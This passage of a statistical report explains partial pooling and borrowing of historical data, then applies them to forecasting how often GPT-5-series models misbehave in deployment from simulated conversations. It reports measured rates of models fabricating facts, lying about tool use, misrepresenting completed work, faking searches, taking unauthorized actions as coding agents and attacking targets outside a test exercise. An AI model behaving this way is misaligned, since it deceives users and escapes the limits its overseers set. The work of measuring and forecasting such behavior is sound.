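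A developer could make this mistake by dropping pairs with unusual transfer factors. Removing the most extreme fifth of a large set of normally distributed log factors reduces their standard deviation by about a third, even if every factor was genuine.

Kass's remedy was to mix the model with another in which the entries are unrelated. For roofing tar, he would have combined the pooled result with the original human data, after increasing the variance of those data. He gave no weights, but suppose the two parts have equal weight and the same mean, and the standard deviation of the human data rises from 1.41 to 2. The variance of the mixture is then (1.02² + 2²) / 2 = 2.52, and its standard deviation is 1.59. This is larger than the original 1.41, so allowing for doubt about both the model and the study more than cancels the gain from pooling.

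He still preferred the hierarchical model to the existing method of using the worst result among the species tested. Under that method, a substance looks more dangerous just because more laboratories have tested it. If σ is 0.6, the highest of two equally relevant results is on average 1.4 times the typical potency, and the highest of five is on average twice the typical potency. A developer who plans around the largest transfer factor seen so far would have the same problem.

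### What exchangeability implies about the tests

In their rejoinder to Kass's comment, DuMouchel and Harris defended exchangeability as a starting point. They had considered giving the mouse experiments more weight than the cell experiments, but the mouse test measured only tumor initiation, which might be no more relevant to human lung cancer than mutations in cells. They also suspected that cigarette smoke differed from the other mixtures, since it contains tobacco-specific nitrosamines and relatively few polyaromatic compounds, but they didn't know whether those differences mattered. They preferred not to impose vague and controversial beliefs on readers at the outset. They did analyze one grouping they considered uncontroversial, in which the diesel emissions had similar biological effects.

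They also pointed out that if all interactions are exchangeable, as they assumed, disagreements among animal tests are as informative about σ as disagreements between animals and people. σ can then be estimated largely from laboratory data.

This would help AI developers, who can run many tests before release. With ten behaviors and four different tests of each, a complete table has (10 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 27 degrees of freedom for the interactions. If sampling error is negligible, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.79 to 1.4 times its estimate, which is much narrower than the interval for τ estimated from five pairs with field data.

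But the narrower interval is valid only if deployment differs from the tests no more than the tests differ from one another. Tests that share prompts or graders may give similar results and still all be wrong about deployment.

Toxicology has had this problem. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, examined 479 chemicals tested in both rats and mice. A chemical that caused cancer in one species did so in the other about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Potency was strongly correlated between the two species, but Gold and colleagues suggested that at least 80% of this correlation was an artifact of how experimenters chose doses.

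Standard experiments give animals the highest dose they can tolerate. This dose varies by a factor of 10 million across chemicals, but it is similar in rats and mice. For any one chemical, it limits the estimated potency to a range of about 32-fold. If the tolerated doses were identical in both species and spread evenly over the full range on a log scale, and each potency fell at random within its 32-fold range, the correlation between log potencies would be 0.96. This would be true even though the rat potency's position within its range would not help predict the mouse's.

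A hierarchical model would estimate a small σ from such agreement and apply it to people. A similar artifact could arise in AI tests if two teams stop collecting prompts at the same failure rate.

Direct evidence about people is limited. Gold and colleagues found that 13 of 17 known human carcinogens also caused cancer in rats, and 12 of 16 in mice. These figures don't show how many rodent carcinogens are dangerous to humans, which is what regulators need to know. A later analysis, *Risk assessment of diesel exhaust and lung cancer*, combined human and animal studies using a better measure of dose-response, but still had to assume that extrapolating from animals was appropriate.

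### Borrowing from earlier trials

Clinical trials have a milder version of the problem. A new trial compares a treatment with a control, and an earlier trial may already have measured the response rate under the same control. Using the old data can reduce the number of patients the new trial needs, which matters most in rare diseases and in trials with children. But the old data can mislead if the two control groups differ, so statisticians have devised several priors that limit how much is borrowed from the old trial.

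In *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, Bennett, White and colleagues (2021) compared these priors on an example in which 65 of 100 historical control patients responded. If 50 of 100 control patients in the new trial respond, the estimated response rate under a uniform prior is 50% without borrowing and 57.4% with all the old data added.

The *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old data to a power λ between 0 and 1:

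prior(p) ∝ L(p | old data)^λ × π₀(p)

where π₀ is the prior before either trial. For a response rate, this means that each old patient counts as λ of a patient. With λ = 0.5 and a uniform π₀, the old trial adds 32.5 responses and 17.5 non-responses, and the estimate is (1 + 32.5 + 50) / (2 + 50 + 100) = 54.9%.

It is hard to choose λ before seeing the new data. The *modified power prior* gives λ its own prior distribution so that it can be estimated from the data, but two response rates provide little information about how well two trials agree. Bennett and colleagues found that with a uniform prior on λ, its posterior mean was close to 0.5 even when the observed rates were identical.

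The *commensurate prior* lets the two trials have different true rates and centers the new one on the old one:

logit p_new ~ Normal(mean logit p_old, variance v)

A small v means strong borrowing. (Papers on this prior usually use τ = 1/v, so a large τ in those papers means close agreement.) With v fixed at 0.1, a normal approximation gives the old trial 22% of the weight on the logit scale, and the estimate is 53.4%. This is partial pooling with μ fixed at 0 and v in place of τ². Analysts normally give v a prior and estimate it. In the example, the priors Bennett and colleagues tried for this parameter led to little borrowing when the trials agreed, and borrowing fell slowly as the trials diverged.

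The third method starts from the *meta-analytic-predictive prior*, which is a hierarchical model's forecast for a new trial based on all the earlier ones. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes the robust version that Schmidli and colleagues introduced in 2014:

prior(p) = (1 − w) × forecast from earlier trials + w × vague prior

The weight w is the prior probability that the new trial conflicts with the old ones. It's close to what Kass proposed in 1983, except that the analyst fixes w before seeing the new data and Bayes' rule then updates it. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) notes that the historical trials and the new one are no longer exchangeable under the mixture, because only the new one can come from the vague component.

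With one earlier trial, the forecast is a Beta(65, 35) distribution, and the vague prior is uniform. The probability of exactly 50 responses among 100 patients is 0.0054 under the forecast and 1/101, or 0.0099, under the uniform prior. If w, the weight on the uniform prior, starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0054) = 0.65, and the estimated response rate is 52.6%. If w starts at 0.1, it rises only to 0.17, and the estimate is 56.2%.

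The methods differ more when the conflict is larger. The table adds a new trial in which only 35 of 100 patients respond.

| Method | Estimate if 50 respond | Estimate if 35 respond |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| Power prior, λ = 0.5 | 54.9% | 45.1% |
| Commensurate prior, v = 0.1 | 53.4% | 41.8% |
| Robust mixture, w = 0.5 | 52.6% | 35.3% |
| Complete pooling | 57.4% | 50.0% |

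If λ or v is fixed, the bias keeps growing as the conflict grows. With the mixture, the old trial's posterior weight falls from 86% if 65 respond to 35% if 50 do and 0.06% if 35 do.

### What borrowing costs when the data conflict

Even when the mixture discounts conflicting old data, including them can leave the posterior wider than the new data alone would. In the example with 50 responses, the mixture's standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 4.9 without any old data, because the analyst is unsure which component to believe. Bennett and colleagues also found cases of moderate conflict in which old data widened the posterior.

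They then examined a full trial with up to 200 patients in each group, designed to declare an ineffective treatment successful at most 2.5% of the time. When the true control rate was near the historical 65%, borrowing reduced the estimation error and the number of control patients needed. When the two rates differed moderately, the error was larger than without borrowing. When they differed enough for a method to discard the old data, the results returned to those of an ordinary trial.

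Borrowing did the most damage when the new control group did better than the old one, because the old data then pulled the control estimate down and made the treatment look effective. For the mixture with w = 0.1, the false-positive rate reached about 16%. A larger w lowered this maximum but saved fewer patients. Bennett and colleagues left the commensurate prior out of this comparison because it took too much computing, so its error rates in the same trial are unknown.

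*Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* simulated trials that follow patients over time. Complete pooling increased power by 11.2% when the studies agreed, but when they differed, the false-positive rate was 7.2% to 42.2%, against a target of 5%. One version of the modified power prior kept the rate between 7.8% and 10.4% under moderate or high disagreement. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* notes that no analysis can both gain power from outside data and strictly control false positives.

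### An "unrelated" component for field rates

In the priors used for trials, two data sources agree when their rates are equal, so an AI version has to multiply the laboratory rate by the average transfer factor first. Models that use animal data in the first human trials of a drug include a similar step. *Bridging across patient subgroups in phase I oncology trials* converts animal doses to equivalent human doses using a scaling parameter with a separate prior for each species.

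The vague component also needs more care here than in the trial example. Suppose a laboratory test and an average factor give a forecast of 10 events per 100,000 turns, with a τ of 0.5. We would then expect about one event in the first 10,000 turns of use, but graders find ten. The table shows the resulting estimates for a prior weight w of 0.1 on "unrelated".

| Prior for the field rate | Posterior probability of "unrelated" | Estimated rate per 100,000 |
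|---|---|---|
| Laboratory forecast only | – | 44 |
| Mixture with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 | 12% | 52 |
| Mixture with a log-uniform prior from 1 per million to 1 per 100 | 94% | 96 |

The raw field rate is 100 per 100,000. The uniform prior barely helps because it puts 99% of its probability on rates above 1 in 100, which would produce more than 100 events. Ten events are therefore almost as improbable under this prior as under the laboratory forecast. The log-uniform prior makes each tenfold range of rates equally likely, so ten events are reasonably probable under it and the field data can outweigh the laboratory forecast.

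A developer with field data on other behaviors could improve on a log-uniform prior by using the distribution of field rates across behaviors, without using laboratory data. This would be the equivalent of the human-only distribution in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for bridging across patient subgroups* (2019), where each patient group's parameters come either from a distribution shared with animals or from one shared only with other patient groups. If animals predict human toxicity poorly and the patient groups resemble one another, the posterior shifts to the human-only distribution.

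The mixture also changes the forecast before there are any field data. In the example, the chance of a rate above 100 per 100,000 is about 1 in 500,000 under the laboratory forecast alone, and 1 in 40 with a weight w of 0.1 on the log-uniform component. Most of that difference depends on w, which a single pair can't determine. If there were dozens of pairs, the share of factors far from the rest would give some indication of w. With only a few, the developer has to use judgment, but can at least choose w in advance by checking how large the errors could become, as Bennett and colleagues did.

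Even a well-chosen mixture reduces borrowing only if the available data show a conflict. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* simulated studies in which the current control group had one year of data and historical patients supplied the second year. When the groups agreed in the first year and diverged in the second, the model borrowed heavily and its estimates were biased. Field data from the first weeks after a launch could mislead a developer in the same way if users later start asking for different things.

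## Paired rates from the GPT-5 releases

Every method described so far needs some behaviors with both a laboratory rate and a field rate. For AI, the main public set of such pairs comes from a study that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2026 and revised in July. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply.

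The study tracks 20 behaviors. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing tool results or claiming to keep working in the background.

### How deployment simulation works

To forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4, the team started from users' existing conversations with GPT-5.2. They picked user messages at random and deleted everything that followed each one. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply in an environment meant to resemble ChatGPT. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies with a separate prompt for each behavior, and the team used the share of replies showing each behavior as the forecast.

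After the release, the same graders labeled real GPT-5.4 replies. If a grader misses 30% of the cases in both settings, the error cancels when one rate is divided by the other.

The simulation replaces only one reply per conversation, so it does not include users' reactions to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The field rates come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The sample excludes Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API through which other companies use the models. Someone planning a crime may well prefer a Temporary Chat, so the true rate for some behaviors could be higher than the published one.

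Even at OpenAI's stated floor of one event in 200,000 messages, a simulation of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no events.

### Three forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One repeats the previous model's field rate, and the other uses the log-log lines described earlier, fitted to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 for each of the nine behaviors with Challenging Prompts. The table gives all three forecasts and the outcome, per 100,000 replies.

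| Behavior | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation | Challenging Prompts line | GPT-5.4 field rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | – | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | – | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
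| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | – | 34.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | – | 32.1 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | – | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
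| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | – | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | – | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Stated evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | – | 2.2 |

The study measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and deployment rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 5 or 20 for a true rate of 10 is off by a factor of 2. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 for the simulation across the releases. Over 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and deployment rates on the log scale.

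These figures are less impressive than they look because the behaviors differ so much in frequency. Fabricated facts were almost 150 times as common as stated evaluation awareness, so any forecast that ranks the behaviors roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the table give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the GPT-5.2 rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

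The simulation did better when behavior changed a lot. Of the 27 changes between successive models in the nine behaviors with Challenging Prompts, 13 were by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these, and the Challenging Prompts did so for 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because every model scored 0% on extremism. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, both little better than guessing.

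Before a release, a developer most needs to know about large changes. Repeating the old rate can never predict one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller error than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed this much.

Its worst failure, also among those 11, was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found in retrospect that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 21 times as high. If the log errors followed a normal distribution and the median error were a factor of 1.5, this one would be five standard deviations from zero. A developer who relied on the median error would have been far too confident in the prediction for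 this behavior.

### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and three hypotheses in advance. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the previous-rate forecast over all 20 behaviors. The second was that it would beat the Challenging Prompts lines on the nine behaviors that have them. The third was that no new kind of misalignment would appear in GPT-5.4 above about 3 cases per 100,000 replies. Their audit of real conversations found none.

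For the first two, they scored each forecast by its *negative log-likelihood*, which is low when the forecast makes the observed count probable. The same proportional error raises this score more for common behavior than for rare behavior, so the simulation's 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts raised its score more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking did.

The team registered the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the results, but not strictly made before deployment. Two corrections followed once the outcomes were known. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

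| Forecasts | Better than previous rate | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after improvements | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each difference in score was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Nine behaviors allow 512 patterns of signs. In the final analysis, 24 of these favored the simulation at least as strongly as the observed pattern did, which gives a p-value of 24/512 = 0.047.

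One correction fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts and made them more accurate. The other fixed a typing error in the April registration, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and made the previous-rate forecast look much worse than it was. Recalculating the scores shows that correcting this number accounts for the whole reversal in the main comparison, from a small average advantage for the simulation to a small disadvantage.

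The main hypothesis therefore has no support, but this result depends on which categories are included. The simulation would have had the better average score if fabricated facts were excluded, but excluding lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise, would have made its score much worse.

The evidence against the Challenging Prompts lines is stronger, but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmatory, since they corrected the forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Three behaviors also account for 97% of the simulation's advantage: non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, which both had zeros in the laboratory data, and sexual content, where the line's negative slope led to a forecast that the field rate would fall, but it rose.

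The scores also imply that repeating the previous field rate would have beaten the lines by almost as much as the simulation did, so a developer who already knew GPT-5.2's field rates would have predicted better without the Challenging Prompts than by using them in this way. A hierarchical version of the lines might still make better predictions from the same data.

### Where the simulation goes wrong

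A simulated rate can differ from the field rate because the simulated environment differs from ChatGPT, or because people write different things to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a second simulation of GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The gap between this simulation and the real GPT-5.4 rate measures the environment error, and the gap between the two simulations measures the effect of the changed prompts. On the log scale, the two errors add up to the full forecast error, and they can partly cancel.

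The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

Environment errors may be easier to correct than changes in what users ask for, especially if the errors are stable. The simulated harassment rate was too low for all three forecast models, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. Before releasing a new model, a developer can measure such a bias by simulating the old model and comparing the result with its known field rate.

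One way to estimate a new model's field rate is to multiply the old model's field rate by the ratio of their simulated rates. For hate, the simulation gave 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Applying that increase to GPT-5.2's field rate of 17.8 gives 31, which is closer to the actual 39 than the simulated 25.1. Over the 27 comparisons with published figures, this calculation has a median error of 1.42, compared with 1.55 for the simulated rate and 1.47 for the old field rate. The improvement is small, and the analysis was done after the fact.

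Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the team used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, the codebase as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

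The prompts also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly field rates within the first three deployments and found that the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, but the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also revised system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, which complicates the comparison. Williams and colleagues conclude that simulations should probably use the most recent conversations. Their own simulations used a sample from the whole deployment.

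Some of this weekly variation must be counting error. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A behavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would produce fewer than three cases a week, so its measured rate could easily double or halve by chance. Separating counting error from real drift would need a model with its own term for weekly drift. If the drift is real, it limits how precisely anyone can forecast a field rate, however large the simulation.

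### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

The average error with WildChat was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. (These appear to be geometric means. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's arithmetic mean would be 2.6, because of calculator hacking.) Using WildChat to pick the better of two models worked 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to tell rare failures from common ones, but it would be of little use for detecting a modest change between releases.

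Outsiders usually can't see a model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before replying) either. When the team hid this reasoning from the graders, the average WildChat error for the deceptive behaviors rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviors. The correlation between WildChat rates and field rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the field rate.

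For the six behaviors the researchers considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use. Treating all 19 behaviors as exchangeable would give a spread of errors too wide for ordinary chat and probably too narrow for agents, so the hierarchical model should treat the two groups differently.

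### Later models and other developers

Newer OpenAI models have not yet added much to this set of pairs. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would produce harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. By the time it had deployment data to check the forecast, it had changed the simulation so much that it judged a fair comparison infeasible, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

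The new harassment forecast was 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. But the simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the sixfold drop between the two forecasts therefore reflects changes in measurement or traffic rather than a better model. A developer who put both numbers into one hierarchical model would mistake those changes for a change in the model's behavior.

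OpenAI checked the new simulation on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI used the variance 1/x + 1/y, where x and y are the two counts, to decide which errors were more than noise. Most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with noise, but several for misaligned behavior were not. This check tests only the environment, since the prompts came from the same deployment as the field rates.

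The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a coding agent, took severe unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation, and that monitoring of real internal use showed an increase "of similar magnitude". That supports the simulation, but nobody outside the company can calculate a transfer factor without the two models' rates from real use.

In the simulation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Assuming the counts are independent, Astra's rate is 0.47 times Sol's, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.70. Counts of the same flags in deployment would complete the pair and show whether the improvement carried over.

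Tests by outside institutes are harder to pair with field data. In simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. That change reduced the test rate 30-fold, so a comparable field rate would have to come from users who gave similar instructions.

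Sheahan and Carroll also tested other companies' models, running 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asking GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and their ranking on the WildChat test was almost the same as their ranking on Petri. Both rankings come from laboratory tests, and Sheahan and Carroll had no field rates for the other companies' models because developers can't share private conversations with one another.

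## A partial-pooling analysis of the GPT-5 rates

Williams and colleagues did not fit the hierarchical model, but the rates they published are enough to fit it. Except where a source is named, the results below are new calculations from their rounded rates. The simpler formulas for normal distributions are accurate enough because most of the counts are large.

### From simulation to deployment

If we treat the simulated rate as the laboratory rate, each of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors gives one estimate of δ, the log of the field rate divided by the simulated rate. The estimates have a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so the field rate was on average 1.5 times the simulated rate. Most of the spread comes from calculator hacking, whose field rate was 21 times its simulated rate. For the other 19 behaviors, the mean is 0.25 (a factor of 1.3) and the standard deviation is 0.51.

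A 95% prediction range for a new behavior has to allow for the scatter and for the error in the estimated mean. With 20 behaviors, it is

0.39 ± 2.09 × 0.80 × √(1 + 1/20)

The multiplier is 2.09 rather than 1.96 because the standard deviation is an estimate. As factors, the range is 0.27 to 8.1, or 0.43 to 3.9 without calculator hacking. If a simulation finds 10 cases of some new behavior per 100,000 replies, the developer should expect between 3 and 81 per 100,000 in deployment, or between 4 and 39 if calculator hacking can be ignored.

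The assumption that the field rate is proportional to the laboratory rate looks about right across these behaviors. When the slope α is left free, its estimate is 0.92 (standard error 0.08) excluding calculator hacking and 0.80 including it. Sheahan and Carroll found a slope of 1.2 when they used public WildChat conversations instead of private ones.

The average factor depends on how the simulation was built. OpenAI published its first simulated rates for 11 kinds of disallowed content in March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4. The field rates turned out higher for 10 of the 11, by an average factor of 1.8, although OpenAI had expected them to be lower because ChatGPT has safeguards that the simulation left out. A prior that only allowed factors below 1 would have seemed reasonable in March, but it would have ruled out the results for those 10. After OpenAI improved the simulation in April,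 the average factor for the same 11 fell to 1.5, and the standard deviation of the log factors fell from 0.57 to 0.49.

### Removing the counting error

Some of the scatter is chance. The field counts are easy to recover from the published rates and sample sizes, but the simulation counts are harder to recover because Williams and colleagues do not state how many replies they simulated.

Each simulated rate is (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is a whole number of events and N is the number of replies, so only some values of N can produce the published, rounded figures. The rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 fit an N of about 185,000. For disallowed content in GPT-5.4, the smallest N that fits is about 336,000. The rates for deception and the other misaligned actions do not fit that N but do fit several others.

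With a simulation of 200,000 to 336,000 replies, the average counting variance is between 0.05 and 0.09. Subtracting it gives the between-pair spread, τ:

| | All 20 behaviors | Without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Average factor | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation of the log factors | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| τ after removing counting error | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| 95% range for a new behavior's observed factor | 0.27 to 8.1 | 0.43 to 3.9 |

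The unknown sample size matters little, because τ in the last column would still be 0.50 even with an infinitely large simulation. By the 1/τ² rule, a simulation gives at most as much information as about five field events, or about two if the analysis includes calculator hacking.

OpenAI later tested whether each simulation error was more than noise by comparing its log ratio with 1.645 times the standard error. By chance alone, about 2 behaviors in 20 would exceed this limit. For GPT-5.4, 10 to 13 errors exceeded it, depending on the size of the simulation, so most of the differences between behaviors are real.

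Partial pooling changes estimates most for rare behaviors. The field rate for extremism was 3.5 times the simulated rate, but the simulation had only about four events. With μ = 0.25 and τ = 0.46, extremism's own data get 45% of the weight, and pooling reduces the factor to 2.0. The factor for fabricated facts was based on hundreds of simulated events and more than 2,000 real ones, and it stays at 2.5 after pooling.

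### Whether calculator hacking can be dropped

Under a normal distribution fitted to the other 19 behaviors, an error as large as calculator hacking's has a probability of about 1 in 20,000. The probability that the largest of 20 errors would be that large is still only about 1 in 1,000. Either the calculator hacking error comes from a different process or the normal distribution is wrong.

The argument for dropping it is that the team attributes the error to a sampling pipeline they no longer use. If the team is right, the error is weak evidence about the next forecast.

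But nobody flagged calculator hacking as unreliable before seeing the outcome. All 20 behaviors went through the same pipeline, and an analyst looking at the forecasts in April could not have told which one it had spoiled. A developer who removes the worst error after each release will always get a narrow range, for the reason Kass gave when DuMouchel and Harris refined their cancer model. OpenAI makes a related point about decisions, that a large predicted increase may just be an artifact if the simulation is known to be badly wrong now and then.

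The data do not show how often such errors happen. One in 20 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

A reasonable compromise is a mixture in which 95% of behaviors come from the narrow distribution and 5% come from one with the same center and a standard deviation of 2. The 5% share and the standard deviation of 2 are assumptions. The mixture's 95% range is 0.39 to 4.2, almost the same as without calculator hacking. But the 99% range grows from 0.34–4.9 to 0.10–17, and the probability of a factor above 20 rises from practically zero to about 1 in 240. Dropping calculator hacking therefore does little harm in routine forecasts, but it is a mistake for a behavior where a twentyfold error would change the decision to release.

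### The simulation over three releases

Williams and colleagues also published simulated forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, covering nine kinds of disallowed content. The average factor was 1.33 for GPT-5.1, 1.42 for GPT-5.2 and 1.34 for GPT-5.4. These averages agree more closely than the scatter within each release would suggest, so some of the agreement is luck.

The spread was much less stable. The standard deviation of the log factors was 0.34 for GPT-5.1, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for GPT-5.4. Counting error could explain all of the scatter for GPT-5.1, but it leaves a τ of about 0.64 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4.

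Most of the trouble with GPT-5.2 came from the conversations. The team replayed conversations that users had had with GPT-5.1, and the forecast for violent wrongdoing was 6.2 per 100,000. When the team replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, the simulated rate was 26.2, close to the field rate of 24.9. The next two largest errors shrink in the same way:

| Behavior, GPT-5.2 | Simulated on GPT-5.1's conversations | Simulated on its own | Field rate |
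|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. The main source of error therefore differed between releases, so a τ estimated from one release may not suit another.

A behavior's factor in one release is also a poor predictor of its factor in the next. Splitting the variance of the 27 log factors into behavior, release and interaction components gives estimates of zero for behavior and release. Harassment seems to be an exception because its bias is steady, but one consistent behavior out of nine could be due to chance.

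### Disallowed content and misaligned actions

In GPT-5.4, the 11 kinds of disallowed content have an average factor of 1.47 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The other nine behaviors, nearly all misaligned actions, have an average factor of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 0.51 without calculator hacking. A t-test on the difference gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the groups could have the same average, but they could also differ by a factor of two.

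A correction learned from one group of behaviors can make forecasts for another group worse. In GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the field rates for the nine kinds of disallowed content averaged 1.38 times the simulated rates. Multiplying all the GPT-5.4 forecasts by 1.38 would have reduced the median error for disallowed content from a factor of 1.55 to 1.26, but increased it for the remaining behaviors from 1.37 to 1.77.

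Treating all 20 behaviors as exchangeable would have improved the forecasts for one group but worsened those for the other. A model with a separate average for each group would avoid this, and it could still use a single τ for both because their spreads are nearly equal when calculator hacking is excluded. But calculator hacking is one of the misaligned actions, and including it raises that group's standard deviation to 1.10. Sheahan and Carroll's much larger WildChat errors for agent-related behaviors are another reason to give that group a wider distribution, though nine behaviors are too few to determine how much wider it should be.

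### Adding the previous field rate

A developer who has already released one model also knows its field rates. Across all 20 behaviors, the log of the ratio of GPT-5.4's field rate to GPT-5.2's has a standard deviation of 0.77, about the same as the simulation's. Without calculator hacking, it is 0.75, much worse than the simulation's 0.51.

Averaging the two forecasts on the log scale should do better than either forecast alone if their errors are fairly independent. With equal weights, the standard deviation falls to 0.70, and the error for calculator hacking falls from a factor of 21 to a factor of 8. However, the median error rises slightly, from 1.47 for the simulation alone to 1.60.

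The best weights depend almost entirely on whether calculator hacking is included. Fitted to all 20 behaviors, they are 45% on the simulation and 55% on the old field rate. Without calculator hacking, they are 96% and 4%, so the old field rate adds almost nothing.

The data from the earlier releases are not enough to settle the question either. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the nine kinds of disallowed content, calculated on the log scale and converted back to a factor.

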